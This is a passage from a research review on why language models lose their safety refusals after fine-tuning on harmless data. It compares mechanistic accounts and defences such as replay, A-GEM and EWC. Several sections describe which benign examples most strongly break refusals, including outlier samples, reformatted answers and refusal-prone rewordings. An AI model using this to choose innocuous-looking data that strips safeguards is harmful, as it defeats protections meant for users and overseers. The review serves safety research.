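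Recall recovered by itself with the invented people but not with the products. A plausible explanation is that the kind of product hints at the kind of manufacturer, so the shared direction remained useful for predicting the new answers and training never removed it. But the two datasets differ in other ways too, and this comparison used only one pretrained model.

### Damage in the late layers

None of those experiments on facts involves refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* studies refusals after benign fine-tuning and locates the damage in the late layers, which turn detected harm into a refusal.

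Part of the argument uses the Fisher matrix, which Springer and colleagues also use to measure sensitivity in their theory. For refusals, the most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the curvature in the top 64 directions, compared with 27% for science questions. In the second-to-last layer, the figures were 72% and 22%. Refusals seem to depend on very few directions, although some of the difference could be because refusals of unrelated requests use much the same words.

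After benign fine-tuning, curvature rose only in the last few layers and continued to fall in the middle layers. The paper concludes that the earlier layers still represent harm, but their connection to the output has become fragile. However, curvature shows where refusals are sensitive to weight changes, and those may not be the layers whose weights changed most.

More direct evidence comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to its intermediate hidden states to show which tokens each layer would predict. The researchers used it to track the refusal margin, the model's score for beginning a refusal minus its score for beginning to comply. In the safety-trained model, the margin became positive in the late layers. After benign fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher, so the margin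 never became positive. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes a similar pattern in poorly aligned reasoning models, whose internal refusal signal stays high during the reasoning and drops over the last few tokens before the answer.

The researchers then copied hidden states from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time, at the position where the reply begins. Copying the final layer's state restored 96.9% of the refusal margin. This result was nearly guaranteed, because the scores for the next token depend only on that state, one last normalisation and the output weights. The copy would restore the margin wherever the damage had started, including in the bottom layers that Zheng and colleagues identified. Copying earlier states had less effect, which is more informative because it suggests that the later layers of the fine-tuned model override them.

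The paper also argues that benign fine-tuning harms refusals selectively, but its results support this better for Qwen than for Llama. It tested versions of both models given extra training on about 10,000 refusals. After 100 Alpaca examples, Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate rose from 0% to 67.5%, while its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 73.7% to 68.7%. Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score fell from 63.1% to 47.2%, a large loss on a test where guessing gives 25%. After 5,000 examples it was 27.6%, and the paper attributes the decline at that scale to catastrophic forgetting.

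### What has to survive for a refusal to be hidden

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, tested whether Llama3-8B still had knowledge of harm after benign fine-tuning. They measured its hidden states on harmful requests along two directions, one separating harmless from harmful prompts and the other separating compliance from refusal. Fine-tuning moved the states only slightly towards "harmless" but much further towards compliance. Harmful and harmless prompts also remained clearly separate in a two-dimensional plot. Training on openly harmful data may damage these representations more. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) found that the internal directions for harmfulness had turned by 54.4° on average after such training.

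Models can recognise harm before they receive any refusal training, so even perfect recognition after fine-tuning wouldn't show that this training had survived. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. A simple classifier could detect harmful requests from the base models' internal activity, and later training did not systematically improve this detection. In all 18 pairs, however, later training strengthened the MLP layers' contribution to refusing harmful requests specifically. The median share of this contribution from the last quarter of the network rose from 23% to 64%.

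The loss-of-access account faces a serious difficulty. If pretraining supplies the recognition of harm and refusal training supplies the link from recognition to refusal, a model that recognises harm but no longer refuses may have lost what refusal training taught it. The logit-lens result is better evidence for the account, since a refusal score that still rises suggests part of the link remains. But the researchers computed the score only on harmful prompts, so it might also rise on harmless ones.

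A comparison with harmless prompts would help to settle the matter. Let $m(x)$ be the refusal margin on prompt $x$, and write the effect of fine-tuning as

$$m_{\text{after}}(x) = m_{\text{before}}(x) - c + \varepsilon(x),$$

where $c$ is a shift common to all prompts and $\varepsilon(x)$ is a change specific to one. Suppose the margin starts at +4 on a harmful request and −6 on a harmless one. A common shift of 5 lowers them to −1 and −11. The model now answers both, but adding 5 back would restore the refusal without making the model refuse the harmless request. If the harmful request had instead fallen to −11 as well, no uniform correction could separate the two again. For refusals, the equivalent of Palit and colleagues' experiment would be to remove the common shift after benign fine-tuning and then measure both attack success rate and over-refusal.

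There is some reason to expect their mechanism to apply to refusals. In a chat model, every reply begins after the same formatting tokens, so the hidden states at that point probably have much in common. Helpful answers also begin differently from refusals, much as the answers to the new facts came from only one half. And since every example in an ordinary instruction dataset rewards answering, a shift towards compliance might remain useful throughout training, as it did with the real products. In that case, refusals would not return by themselves.

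It is more doubtful that benign fine-tuning produces enough error to cause the same kind of shift. In the fact experiments, the shift began with large errors because the model was confidently wrong about the new people. A safety-trained model already answers most harmless requests, so fine-tuning on them may produce little error that pushes it towards compliance. The amount probably depends on how much the new answers differ from those the model would have given anyway.

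### A kind of forgetting or an alternative to it

Catastrophic forgetting is defined as a loss of performance, so refusals that are hidden rather than erased still count as forgotten, like the skills that Hetherington and Seidenberg's networks quickly relearned. *Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) makes this distinction within forgetting, calling it deep when a network's internal features no longer separate the old categories and shallow when they still separate them but the final classifier gets them wrong.

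The mechanism of Palit and colleagues is also a form of interference, since gradient steps on new data cause both the shift and the erosion. Loss of access therefore fits the broad claim that refusals disappear because later training interferes with them, but it conflicts with the narrower claim that this interference overwrites them. Both processes could also occur in the same model, with a quick loss of access followed by slower erosion.

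If fine-tuning hides refusals through a common shift, one small correction should restore many kinds of refusal, including kinds absent from the repair data. If it erodes them instead, the damage should vary by kind of request, and each kind would need its own examples. Researchers have restored many refusals with a handful of examples, or by starting the reply with "I'm sorry". This suggests that the refusals were hidden, as long as the examples didn't just teach the model to refuse again. Preventing the loss of refusals may be harder than restoring them. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that replaying a few old examples was enough to preserve a network's features, but that preserving its outputs typically took far more.

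## The case that harmless answers train against refusal

Safety-trained models refuse some harmless requests because the wording resembles that of harmful ones. If a customer's data pair such a request with a helpful answer, fine-tuning trains the model to answer where it tended to refuse. The content account holds that this change can generalize to harmful requests. On this view, the model loses its refusals because of the harmless answers it was trained on, not because of a lack of practice, and the same amount of training on different harmless data might leave its refusals intact.

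### How an answer can weaken a refusal elsewhere

A simplified model shows how the lesson could spread. Suppose that a model can begin its reply in only two ways, with a refusal or with an answer. Let $m(x)$ be the refusal margin on request $x$. The probability of a refusal is then

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m(x)}}.$$

If the target for $x$ is an answer, the loss is $-\log(1-p(x))$, and its slope with respect to the margin is exactly $p(x)$. One training step on a harmless request $x$ therefore changes the margin on a harmful request $h$ by about

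$$\Delta m(h) \approx -\eta\; p(x)\; \nabla m(x)\cdot\nabla m(h),$$

where $\nabla m$ is the gradient of the margin.

Because of the factor $p(x)$, a harmless request that the model had a 50% chance of refusing pushes 500 times as hard as one it had a 0.1% chance of refusing. The dot product measures how much refusing $x$ and refusing $h$ depend on the same weights. If they depend on different weights, the model can learn to answer $x$ without becoming any more likely to answer $h$.

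Real answers are much longer than their opening words, and training on the rest of the answer also changes the weights. The formula therefore covers only part of how fine-tuning affects refusals.

### The same answers with more reluctant prompts

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, varied how reluctant the model initially was to answer, while keeping the answers fixed. They took 100 pairs of instructions and answers from a cleaned version of Alpaca and prepared four reworded versions of each instruction, which the model was progressively more likely to refuse. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set separately with LoRA for 250 steps. A judge model scored the replies to 520 harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help).

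| Training prompts | Share refused before training | Mean harm score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 1.01 |
| Original wording | – | 1.00 |
| Reworded, level 1 | 6% | 1.07 |
| Reworded, level 2 | 18% | 1.62 |
| Reworded, level 3 | 49% | 1.72 |
| Reworded, level 4 | 88% | 2.03 |

Training on the original pairs did no measurable damage. The same answers did more damage the more likely the model had been to refuse to give them. Further training alone can't explain this, because every set had the same number of examples and training steps.

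Rewording alone doesn't explain much of the safety loss either. In a longer experiment with 1,000 examples and a smaller Llama model, the attack success rate was 4% after fine-tuning on the unaltered pairs, 16% after ordinary paraphrases, and 94% after prompts reworded to make refusal more likely.

The size of the weight changes is a more serious alternative explanation. If a model leans towards refusing, it gives the target answer a low probability, so the gradient is probably larger. Wang, Hu and colleagues don't report how far the weights moved in the four graded runs. The most damaging set may have moved them furthest, in which case the forgetting account would also predict the most damage. Each level also had only one training run, although the steady increase in damage across four levels is unlikely to be chance.

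A comparison of update directions gives only weak support to the content account. After 25 steps, updates from the reworded prompts had cosine similarities of 0.30 and 0.14 with updates from two openly harmful datasets, almost the same as the 0.29 and 0.11 for the original wording. The gap was wider in the 5% of weights where the two harmless runs differed most, but even there the cosine similarities with the harmful updates were no higher than 0.23.

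A better test would keep the refusal-prone prompts but use refusals as the target answers. If harmless answers erode safety by training the model not to refuse, training on refusals should preserve it. Wang, Hu and colleagues tried this, and the attack success rate fell to zero. However, a model trained on one fixed refusal also refused all 200 harmless test requests, and a model trained on 154 different refusals refused 66.5% of them, up from 3.0% before training. A model that refuses this broadly would pass a safety test whether or not the explanation is right, so they describe the control as unresolved.

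### When the lesson stays narrow

Rewarding answers to refusal-prone prompts doesn't always weaken safety. In another experiment, Wang, Hu and colleagues added alarming words to harmless instructions. The added words could be identified by a simple surface pattern in one condition but not in the other. Before training, the model refused 94% of the instructions in the first condition and 91% in the second. After training, its attack success rate was 5% in the first and 69% in the second.

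They attribute the difference to a shortcut. When there was a pattern, the model could learn to ignore the added words without changing the rest of its refusal behavior. In the formula above, this corresponds to a small dot product between harmless and harmful requests. Across nine such conditions, the initial refusal rate was almost uncorrelated with later safety loss (rank correlation 0.10).

This result makes the content account more precise but also harder to refute. The researchers cannot yet measure in advance whether an arbitrary dataset offers a shortcut, so a defender of the account could blame almost any failed prediction on an unnoticed shortcut.

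### Harmless examples that do unusual damage

Two years earlier, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) had found large differences between harmless examples. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, they ranked the examples in Alpaca and Dolly by their similarity to harmful questions and answers, using either the model's hidden states or its gradients. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples at a time and tested it on 520 harmful requests, counting only replies with the maximum harm score.

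The attack success rate was 13.0% after training on random Alpaca examples. It was 71.0% after training on examples selected with hidden states and 66.5% after training on those selected with gradients, about as high as after training on 100 openly harmful examples (65.8%). The examples selected with hidden states also did more damage than random ones to models not used in the selection, such as Llama-3-8B (57.0% versus 25.9%). Zhang and colleagues later used a related idea to build a filter that flags damaging examples before training by measuring their shift along the direction that separates compliance from refusal.

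Many of the examples that He and colleagues selected were maths problems or had answers in one of a few formats. They therefore took 100 random examples and changed only the format of the answers, which raised the attack success rate from 13.0% to 55.5%. This is some of the best evidence for the content account, because the questions and the substance of the answers stayed the same. One of their conjectures is that training on such answers changes the first few words of a reply, on which refusal heavily depends.

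Wang, Hu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a set of Alpaca examples selected by the 2024 method, and it refused only 2% of them before training. Training on them still produced a harm score of 1.59, compared with 1.13 for ordinary Alpaca examples. If the content of the examples explains the difference, the model must be learning something more from the answers than to comply with requests it had leaned towards refusing.

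Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, looked for outliers without using harmful data for comparison. They gave high scores to examples that would change the weights unusually strongly, adjusting for answer length. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 Alpaca examples and measured harmfulness from 1 to 5 and the quality of ordinary conversation from 1 to 10.

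| Training data | Harm score | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.18 | 5.40 |
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 3.61 |
| 100 outliers | 3.47 | 3.85 |

Fine-tuning on random examples and on outliers lowered the conversation score by similar amounts, but only the outliers weakened refusals. This is evidence against the claim that a model forgets refusals like any other skill, since the random examples seem to have weakened other skills but not refusals. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the conversation score might fall when a model adopts Alpaca's plainer style, even if it has lost no ability.

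However, the way the researchers found the outliers fits the forgetting account, because an example that changes the weights strongly should cause more interference, whatever it teaches. Before the researchers adjusted for length, over 90% of the examples they selected had exceptionally short answers. Guan and colleagues suggest that very short answers concentrate training on the opening words of a reply. This effect would come from the examples' content, even if the model had no initial leaning towards refusal, and it could operate alongside an effect of update size.

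### Similarity to the original safety data

Damage may also depend on which examples taught the model to refuse. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) safety-trained Llama-2 base models on refusal examples that were either similar or dissimilar to a later harmless task, as measured by a model's hidden states. After training on 5,000 of these examples and then fine-tuning on Alpaca, the 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful replies to 44.7% of test requests if the refusal examples had been similar to Alpaca and 39.7% if they had been dissimilar. When the later task was summarising dialogues, the figures were 39.0% and 35.7%.

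The largest gap was 10.3 points, for the 13-billion-parameter model on the summarising task. But that model's similar-data version was already about 6 points less safe before fine-tuning, on average across tasks, so much of the gap may not reflect durability. In an exception to the pattern, a random selection did worse than the similar one when there were only 1,000 refusal examples and Alpaca was the later task.

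Both accounts can explain a modest effect like this. Similar examples probably depend on more of the same weights, so learning to answer one request overlaps more with ceasing to refuse another. The result mainly counts against the idea that the amount of later training alone determines how much safety is lost.

### Safety loss without the outliers

*When Safety Routing Breaks* tested whether removing the most suspect examples prevents safety loss. The researchers selected 100 Alpaca examples with low gradient conflict and, separately, used Guan and colleagues' method to select non-outliers. They used three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two of which had received additional refusal training.

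| Starting model | ASR before | Low-conflict examples | Non-outliers | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released version | 6.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% | 76.2% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 54.2% | 61.8% | 83.0% |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 54.6% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

The paper's conclusion that conflict is sufficient but not necessary depends on calling this damage comparable across subsets. That overstates the similarity, since the careful selections did less damage than random examples in five of six cases, by up to 29 points. But even the best selection left an attack success rate above 50%, which a theory based only on a few bad examples can't easily explain.

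The low-conflict selection may not have removed all the conflict. It ranked examples by how similar their gradients were to those of harmful examples. He and colleagues had found that this ranking doesn't work well, because fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples it rated safest still produced an attack success rate of 53.1%. When they also considered similarity to safe refusals, the 100 lowest-ranked examples produced a rate of only 3.8%. Repeating the 2026 comparison with the second ranking would show whether harmless data with very little conflict still break safety.

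Ordinary data poses a further problem for the narrow version of the content account, in which rewarding compliance on a few prompts the model tends to refuse is the whole mechanism. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses only about 3% of Alpaca instructions, so a random hundred would contain about three that it initially declined. In the 1,000-example experiments of Wang, Hu and colleagues, the attack success rate rose to only 11% when a tenth of the prompts were refusal-prone rewordings, and to 15% when half were. If the narrow version were right, random Alpaca examples shouldn't produce a rate of 76%.

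### Why the two 2026 experiments differ

*Safety Offset Learning* and *When Safety Routing Breaks* both trained the same released model on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples. The model kept its refusals in the first paper and lost most of them in the second, so the starting model can't explain the difference. The number of steps can't explain it either, because the model that kept its refusals trained for 250 steps and the other for only 25 (five passes through 100 examples at a batch size of 20).

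The main difference seems to be which weights the researchers trained. Wang, Hu and colleagues applied rank-8 LoRA to two types of weight matrix, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. The 76% figure comes from updating every weight at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. That rate is lower but applies to far more weights, so the two settings aren't directly comparable.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* includes a LoRA run that nearly settles the matter. After rank-32 LoRA fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the released model had an attack success rate of 2.4%, slightly below where it started. In the paper's main results, full fine-tuning on 100 examples gave 75.4%. Full fine-tuning evidently disrupted the model much more than LoRA did, since it cut the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 68.6% to 55.0%, while LoRA cut it only to 68.2%.

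Other differences probably matter less. Wang, Hu and colleagues used a cleaned version of Alpaca and removed examples with safety-related keywords. The two teams also used different harmful requests and judges, which could affect the absolute scores but could hardly turn near-total refusal into a rate of 75%.

A reasonable reading is that strong updates break refusals with almost any harmless data, while content matters more when updates are small. But full fine-tuning removed most of Qwen2.5-7B's refusals and lowered its MMLU score only a little, so the distinction between strong and small updates doesn't quite match the one between general forgetting and selective damage. Nobody has yet run the graded prompts with full fine-tuning, which would show whether the differences between them persist when every weight can be updated.

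### An objection based on harmful data

In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) argue that generic catastrophic forgetting alone does not adequately explain safety loss. They identified a small group of directions in a model's hidden states that accompany refusal, then tracked them during fine-tuning. As fine-tuning progressed, the hidden states on harmful requests aligned less with these directions, the directions rotated, and the attack success rate rose. They conclude that fine-tuning damages the specific internal structure behind refusals.

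The evidence for this conclusion comes from training on ten harmful examples, a case that even Alssum and colleagues don't attribute to forgetting alone. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless maths, medical and general instruction data, after which 33% to 40% of attacks succeeded, but they report no internal measurements for those runs. They give a longer series of measurements, in which the attack success rate rises from 7% to 41%, but don't state what data produced it.

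Even finding the same internal changes after harmless training wouldn't rule out forgetting. Every skill depends on some structure inside the network, so ordinary forgetting must damage a specific structure too. To show that refusal is special, the researchers would need to take another skill that was learned late and not practised during fine-tuning, and show that the same training leaves its supporting directions intact.

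Their protective method penalises changes to hidden states along the refusal directions. After harmless maths training, it lowered attack success rates on Llama from 34–39% to 3.5–5%, but also reduced maths accuracy by 1.7 points. This shows that the directions matter for refusal, but it is equally consistent with the forgetting account, since continual learning methods also restrict changes that would harm an earlier task.

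### What the forgetting account can absorb

Interference depends on the content of the training examples, because both its first-order and second-order effects depend on the direction of the training step. Someone who attributes the safety loss to forgetting can therefore accept that some harmless examples do far more damage than others, and treat the formula for the refusal margin as a special case of interference.

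Catastrophic forgetting can also explain a result that a simple account based on the content of the training data can't. He et al. found that the gradients of random Alpaca examples had a slightly negative cosine similarity with those of harmful examples, about −0.04. To first order, training on the Alpaca examples should have made harmful answers less likely. The attack success rate nevertheless rose from zero to 13.0%, so the damage must have come from curvature, changes in the gradients during training, or something else that this comparison misses.

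But accepting all this means giving up the strongest version of the forgetting account, in which the size of an update determines the damage regardless of the data's content. It also weakens the comparison with other lost skills. If answers in one format erase refusals and the same answers in another format mostly don't, saying that the model forgot through lack of practice leaves out the most useful part of the explanation, because neither dataset gave it practice at refusing.

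The remaining dispute is over how much the content of the training data matters when the updates are the same size. Researchers could test this by training on the graded prompts until each model's weights had moved equally far, then comparing attack success rates. Equal rates would suggest that the prompts the model was most likely to refuse matter mainly because they produce larger updates. If those prompts still did the most damage, the direction of the update would matter too. Repeating the test with prompts unrelated to refusal, but with answers the model considered equally improbable, would show whether that direction is specific to compliance.

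## How much safety data mixed into fine-tuning protects refusals

If a model loses refusals because the fine-tuning data contains none, mixing in a few should preserve them. With 5% safety data, a batch of 128 examples contains about six refusals, and each update uses the average gradient over all 128 examples.

If safety data make up a share $r$ of the mixture, the average gradient is $(1-r)\,g_{\text{task}} + r\,g_{\text{safe}}$. To first order, one step then changes the safety loss by

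$$\Delta L_{\text{safe}} \approx -\eta\left[(1-r)\,g_{\text{task}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}} + r\,\|g_{\text{safe}}\|^2\right].$$

The last term always lowers the safety loss. It is tiny while the model refuses well, because $g_{\text{safe}}$ is close to zero, and it grows as refusals weaken. Replay therefore corrects a large drift more strongly than a small one.

A simple case shows how much safety data the spring needs. Suppose that the task pushes the weights with constant strength $p$ along a direction in which the safety loss has curvature $h$. The drift stops at the distance $a$ where the two pulls balance, $(1-r)p = rha$, and the safety loss there is

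$$\tfrac{1}{2}ha^2 = \frac{p^2}{2h}\left(\frac{1-r}{r}\right)^2.$$

Raising the share of safety data from 1% to 5% removes 96% of the safety loss. Raising it further to 10% removes only another 3% of the original amount. The forgetting account thus predicts that a small share is enough, that returns diminish quickly, and that extra safety data never make a model less safe.

All this assumes that the replayed examples match the original safety training. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) uses an upper bound on the safety loss in which one part shrinks in proportion to $(1-r)/r$. Adding more of the same data doesn't shrink the other parts, which depend on how much the replayed requests and answers differ from the original ones.

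### Replay compared with other methods

Alssum and colleagues tested replay on a model they had safety-trained themselves. They trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that sound alarming, with helpful answers. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA for three epochs on 5,000 maths problems, 5,000 film-review sentences to label by sentiment, or 10,000 Python exercises.

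Methods that reuse safety data were limited to 250 safety examples for maths and sentiment and 500 for code, equal to 5% of the task data. This limit comes from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), which found that too many safety examples make models refuse harmless requests. The table gives the average attack success rate on three sets of harmful requests.

| Method | What it preserves | Maths | Sentiment | Code |
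|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | Nothing | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% |
| Dark experience replay | Logits on safety examples | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Refresh learning | Refusals in safety examples | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| A-GEM | Loss on safety examples | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Learning without forgetting | Hidden states on task prompts | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| MagMax | Large weight changes from safety training | 16.0% | 2.2% | 9.3% |
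| Elastic weight consolidation | Weights important for refusals | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% |

After plain fine-tuning on maths, the model answered two thirds of the harmful requests. Dark experience replay, a form of logit distillation, almost eliminated this loss. If $z$ stands for the safety-trained model's logits on a stored safety example, the method minimises

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\|f_\theta(x) - z\|^2.$$

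Ordinary mixing instead trains on the written refusals, and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado treat the two as distinct training signals. Refresh learning does train on the refusals, taking a small unlearning step before each update, and it protected the model equally well. Both methods lowered maths accuracy from 24.8% to 22.0%, and refresh learning also lowered sentiment accuracy from 95.4% to 87.3%.

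A-GEM, the gradient projection method, in effect chooses a new dose of safety data at every step. If $g_{\text{task}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}}$ is negative, it replaces the task gradient with

$$g_{\text{task}} - \frac{g_{\text{task}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\|g_{\text{safe}}\|^2}\,g_{\text{safe}}.$$

A-GEM adds just enough of the safety gradient to cancel the first-order damage when the dot product is negative, and changes nothing when it is positive. Yi and colleagues measured almost no conflict on harmless data, but if the two gradients had never opposed each other, A-GEM would have produced the same model as plain fine-tuning, with an attack success rate of 66.0% on maths instead of 0.9%. Gradients from small samples are noisy, so some of the conflict may be accidental, but harmless data probably do conflict with refusals at some point in training.

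Learning without forgetting protects refusals without using safety data, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that refusals need practice. It penalises changes in the model's last hidden state on the customer's own prompts, which here are maths problems. Interference could explain the protection, since an update that changes hidden states little on maths problems may also change them little on other prompts. The loss-of-access account also explains it, because a shift common to all prompts would appear on maths problems, where the penalty would limit it. Some of the protection may come from learning less, as this method gave the lowest maths accuracy (20.4%).

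### Why protecting important weights failed on maths

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is one of the best-known remedies for catastrophic forgetting. It estimates how important each weight is for the old task and makes important weights expensive to change:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{safe}})^2.$$

Here $\theta_i^{\text{safe}}$ is the value of weight $i$ after safety training. The weight's importance, $F_i$, is the average squared derivative of the log-probability of the safety answers with respect to that weight.

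EWC was by far the worst of the six protective methods on maths, but not on the other tasks. On sentiment it matched A-GEM. On code it reduced the attack success rate to 8.7%, but the model's score on programming tests fell from 20.7% to 8.5%. EWC's penalty was strong enough to block much of the learning on code, yet it didn't prevent most of the safety loss on maths, which suggests that it was restraining the wrong weight changes.

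One reason could be that EWC underrates the weights behind confident answers. In *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, Liu and Chang (2026) show that the importance EWC gives to weights in a classifier's final layer is proportional to $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct answer. This factor falls from 0.25 at a probability of 50% to 0.0001 at 99%. EWC averages importance over requests, and the few that the model is unsure about dominate the average, so the weights behind its firmest refusals may get little protection. Raising $\lambda$ doesn't correct this imbalance, because it strengthens the penalty on every weight by the same factor. Liu and Chang demonstrated the problem on image classifiers, and nobody has shown that it explains the result on refusals.

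EWC also treats each weight separately, but the curvature measurements in *When Safety Routing Breaks* suggest that refusals depend on a few directions that each combine many weights. Suppose the safety loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}k(w_1 + \dots + w_n)^2$ and all $n$ weights move from zero by the same small amount $\delta$. The true loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}kn^2\delta^2$, but EWC adds up the effect of each weight separately and gets only $\tfrac{1}{2}kn\delta^2$, so with 1,000 weights it would underestimate the damage by a factor of 1,000.

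EWC's failure is only weak evidence against the forgetting account, because EWC often fails to prevent ordinary forgetting too. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) cites earlier findings that EWC does poorly when the model isn't told which task an input belongs to, and a chat model isn't told this. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that restricting weights alone isn't enough, because activations can still drift.

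### Fewer examples, and the cost in over-refusal

Alssum and colleagues also reduced the number of safety examples in the maths experiment. With dark experience replay, the attack success rate was 2.3% with 250 examples, 2.4% with 150 and 3.5% with 50. However, the 2.3% matches their result when a tenth of the training data were openly harmful, rather than the 0.5% for harmless data. The test therefore shows that 50 examples, or 1%, protected strongly against a dataset that produced a rate of 76.7% without them. Harmless data should be easier to counteract, but the paper has no figure for that case.

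The over-refusal rates also come from runs with poisoned data. After maths training, the model refused 14.4% of harmless but alarming requests with dark experience replay, 3.0% with learning without forgetting, and 1.3% with plain fine-tuning. The rate for plain fine-tuning is low because the model answered nearly everything. Without a rate for the safety-trained model before fine-tuning, we can't tell whether replay made it more cautious or preserved its existing caution.

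The composition of the replayed data may have contributed. Half of the original safety data were harmless requests with helpful answers, but the replayed examples contained only harmful requests and refusals. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests that the harmless half matters, although it studied training on safety data alone. Adding an equal number of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on such prompts from 74–84% to 30–51%, but raised the attack success rate from 2–3% to 5–8%.

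### The plateau in GPT-3.5 Turbo

Qi and colleagues found much weaker protection in 2023. They mixed examples from the *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* dataset into Alpaca's roughly 50,000 examples and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the mixture for one epoch.

| Safety examples added | Approximate share | Harmfulness rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 31.8% |
| 250 | 0.5% | 21.8% |
| 500 | 1% | 19.7% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 22.1% |

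The rate before fine-tuning was 5.5%, and no mixture came close to it. The slight rise at the end is eight replies out of 330 and could be chance, but the plateau counts against the spring model, which predicts that raising the share from 0.5% to 2% would reduce the remaining safety loss about sixteenfold, at least in a run long enough to reach the balance point. Qi and colleagues reported no over-refusal rates for these mixtures, so the partial protection may have come with more refusals of harmless requests.

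The researchers had expected mixed-in safety data to fall short of restoring the original model's safety. OpenAI had trained that model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, whereas mixing only trains it to imitate written refusals, which may not make it as safe. If that explanation is right, mixing should work fully on a model that learned its refusals by imitation, but no amount of it should fully restore a model that had preference training.

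Fang and colleagues ran experiments relevant to both predictions. They first used an OLMo 2 model that had only been through instruction tuning, and whose safety data are public. Fine-tuning on five harmless tasks raised its average rate of harmful replies from 0.60% to 0.95%, and mixing in 10% of the original safety data kept it at 0.60%. This agrees with Qi and colleagues' explanation, but there was very little safety loss to prevent.

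Llama-3-8B-Instruct is a harder test because Meta did use preference training on it. Its rate rose from 3.73% to 6.28% after fine-tuning without safety data. Meta's safety data aren't public, so Fang and colleagues prompted the model to produce requests of the kind it would refuse, in 38 areas from theft to self-harm, and recorded its replies. Mixing in 10% of this unfiltered data gave a rate of 5.91%, only slightly below the rate without safety data. After they filtered the requests, deleting the unsafe replies gave 4.99%, while replacing them with refusals gave 0.58%, well below the original 3.73%.

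Imitating refusals can therefore reduce harmful replies below the level preference training achieved, so the training method can't be a general barrier. The choice of refusals seems to matter more. Fang and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal, so the 0.58% may also reflect a model that refuses too much.

The result for the raw replies is hard to explain by forgetting, because rehearsing the model's own behavior should have kept the model near 3.73%. But some of those replies complied with harmful requests and may have trained the model to do so more often.

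GPT-3.5 Turbo's plateau could have had a similar cause. The added examples weren't OpenAI's own safety data, and the largest share was only 2%. Since OpenAI has shut the model down, nobody can repeat the experiment with 5% or with different refusals.

### Safety data that make a model less safe

The source of the safety data can even reverse the effect of mixing. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on seven harmless tasks, including maths, medical questions and translation. For every 100 task examples, they added one safety example from either Aegis or BeaverTails, two public safety datasets. They chose the safety examples at random or with their own selection method. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the seven tasks.

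| Model | No safety data | Aegis, random | Aegis, selected | BeaverTails, random | BeaverTails, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20.2% | 7.5% | 4.3% | 59.2% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.1% | 13.8% | 4.6% | 50.1% | 12.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.8% | 37.8% | 30.0% | 88.3% | 62.4% |

Random examples from BeaverTails nearly tripled Llama's attack success rate. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to noisy examples. In one they cite, the question is about slipping an insect into somebody's food, and the dataset's reference answer describes a friend who enjoys eating bugs and discusses how to offer him a new kind. The original Llama model refused the same request.

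Even if an answer like this is harmless, it trains the model to comply where it would have refused, which is the mechanism in the content account. The damage also occurs with larger shares of safety data. When Fang and colleagues mixed in 10% BeaverTails data, after removing every answer labelled unsafe, Llama's rate of harmful replies rose from 6.28% to 31.60%.

Zhang and colleagues then varied the share of safety data while training on maths problems. With BeaverTails, more safety data made the models less safe. With Aegis, a few examples sharply reduced the attack success rate, but adding more sometimes raised it again. The researchers suggest the models overfitted to the few kinds of harm the examples covered. Where safety improved, the models generally refused more of the harmless requests in XSTest.

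Fang and colleagues found a similar reversal with their own generated data. On WildJailbreak, a set of harmful requests, Llama's rate after maths training was 0.86% with a 10% share of safety data and 8.07% with 30%, still well below the 22.88% without any. They attribute the rise to noise in the added data. Useful examples may also have run out, because the researchers wanted rewritten failures to make up half of the safety data, but these were less than a tenth of what the model had generated. The simple spring model doesn't allow for such a reversal because it treats every safety example as an equally good substitute for the original training.

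### Which refusals protect best

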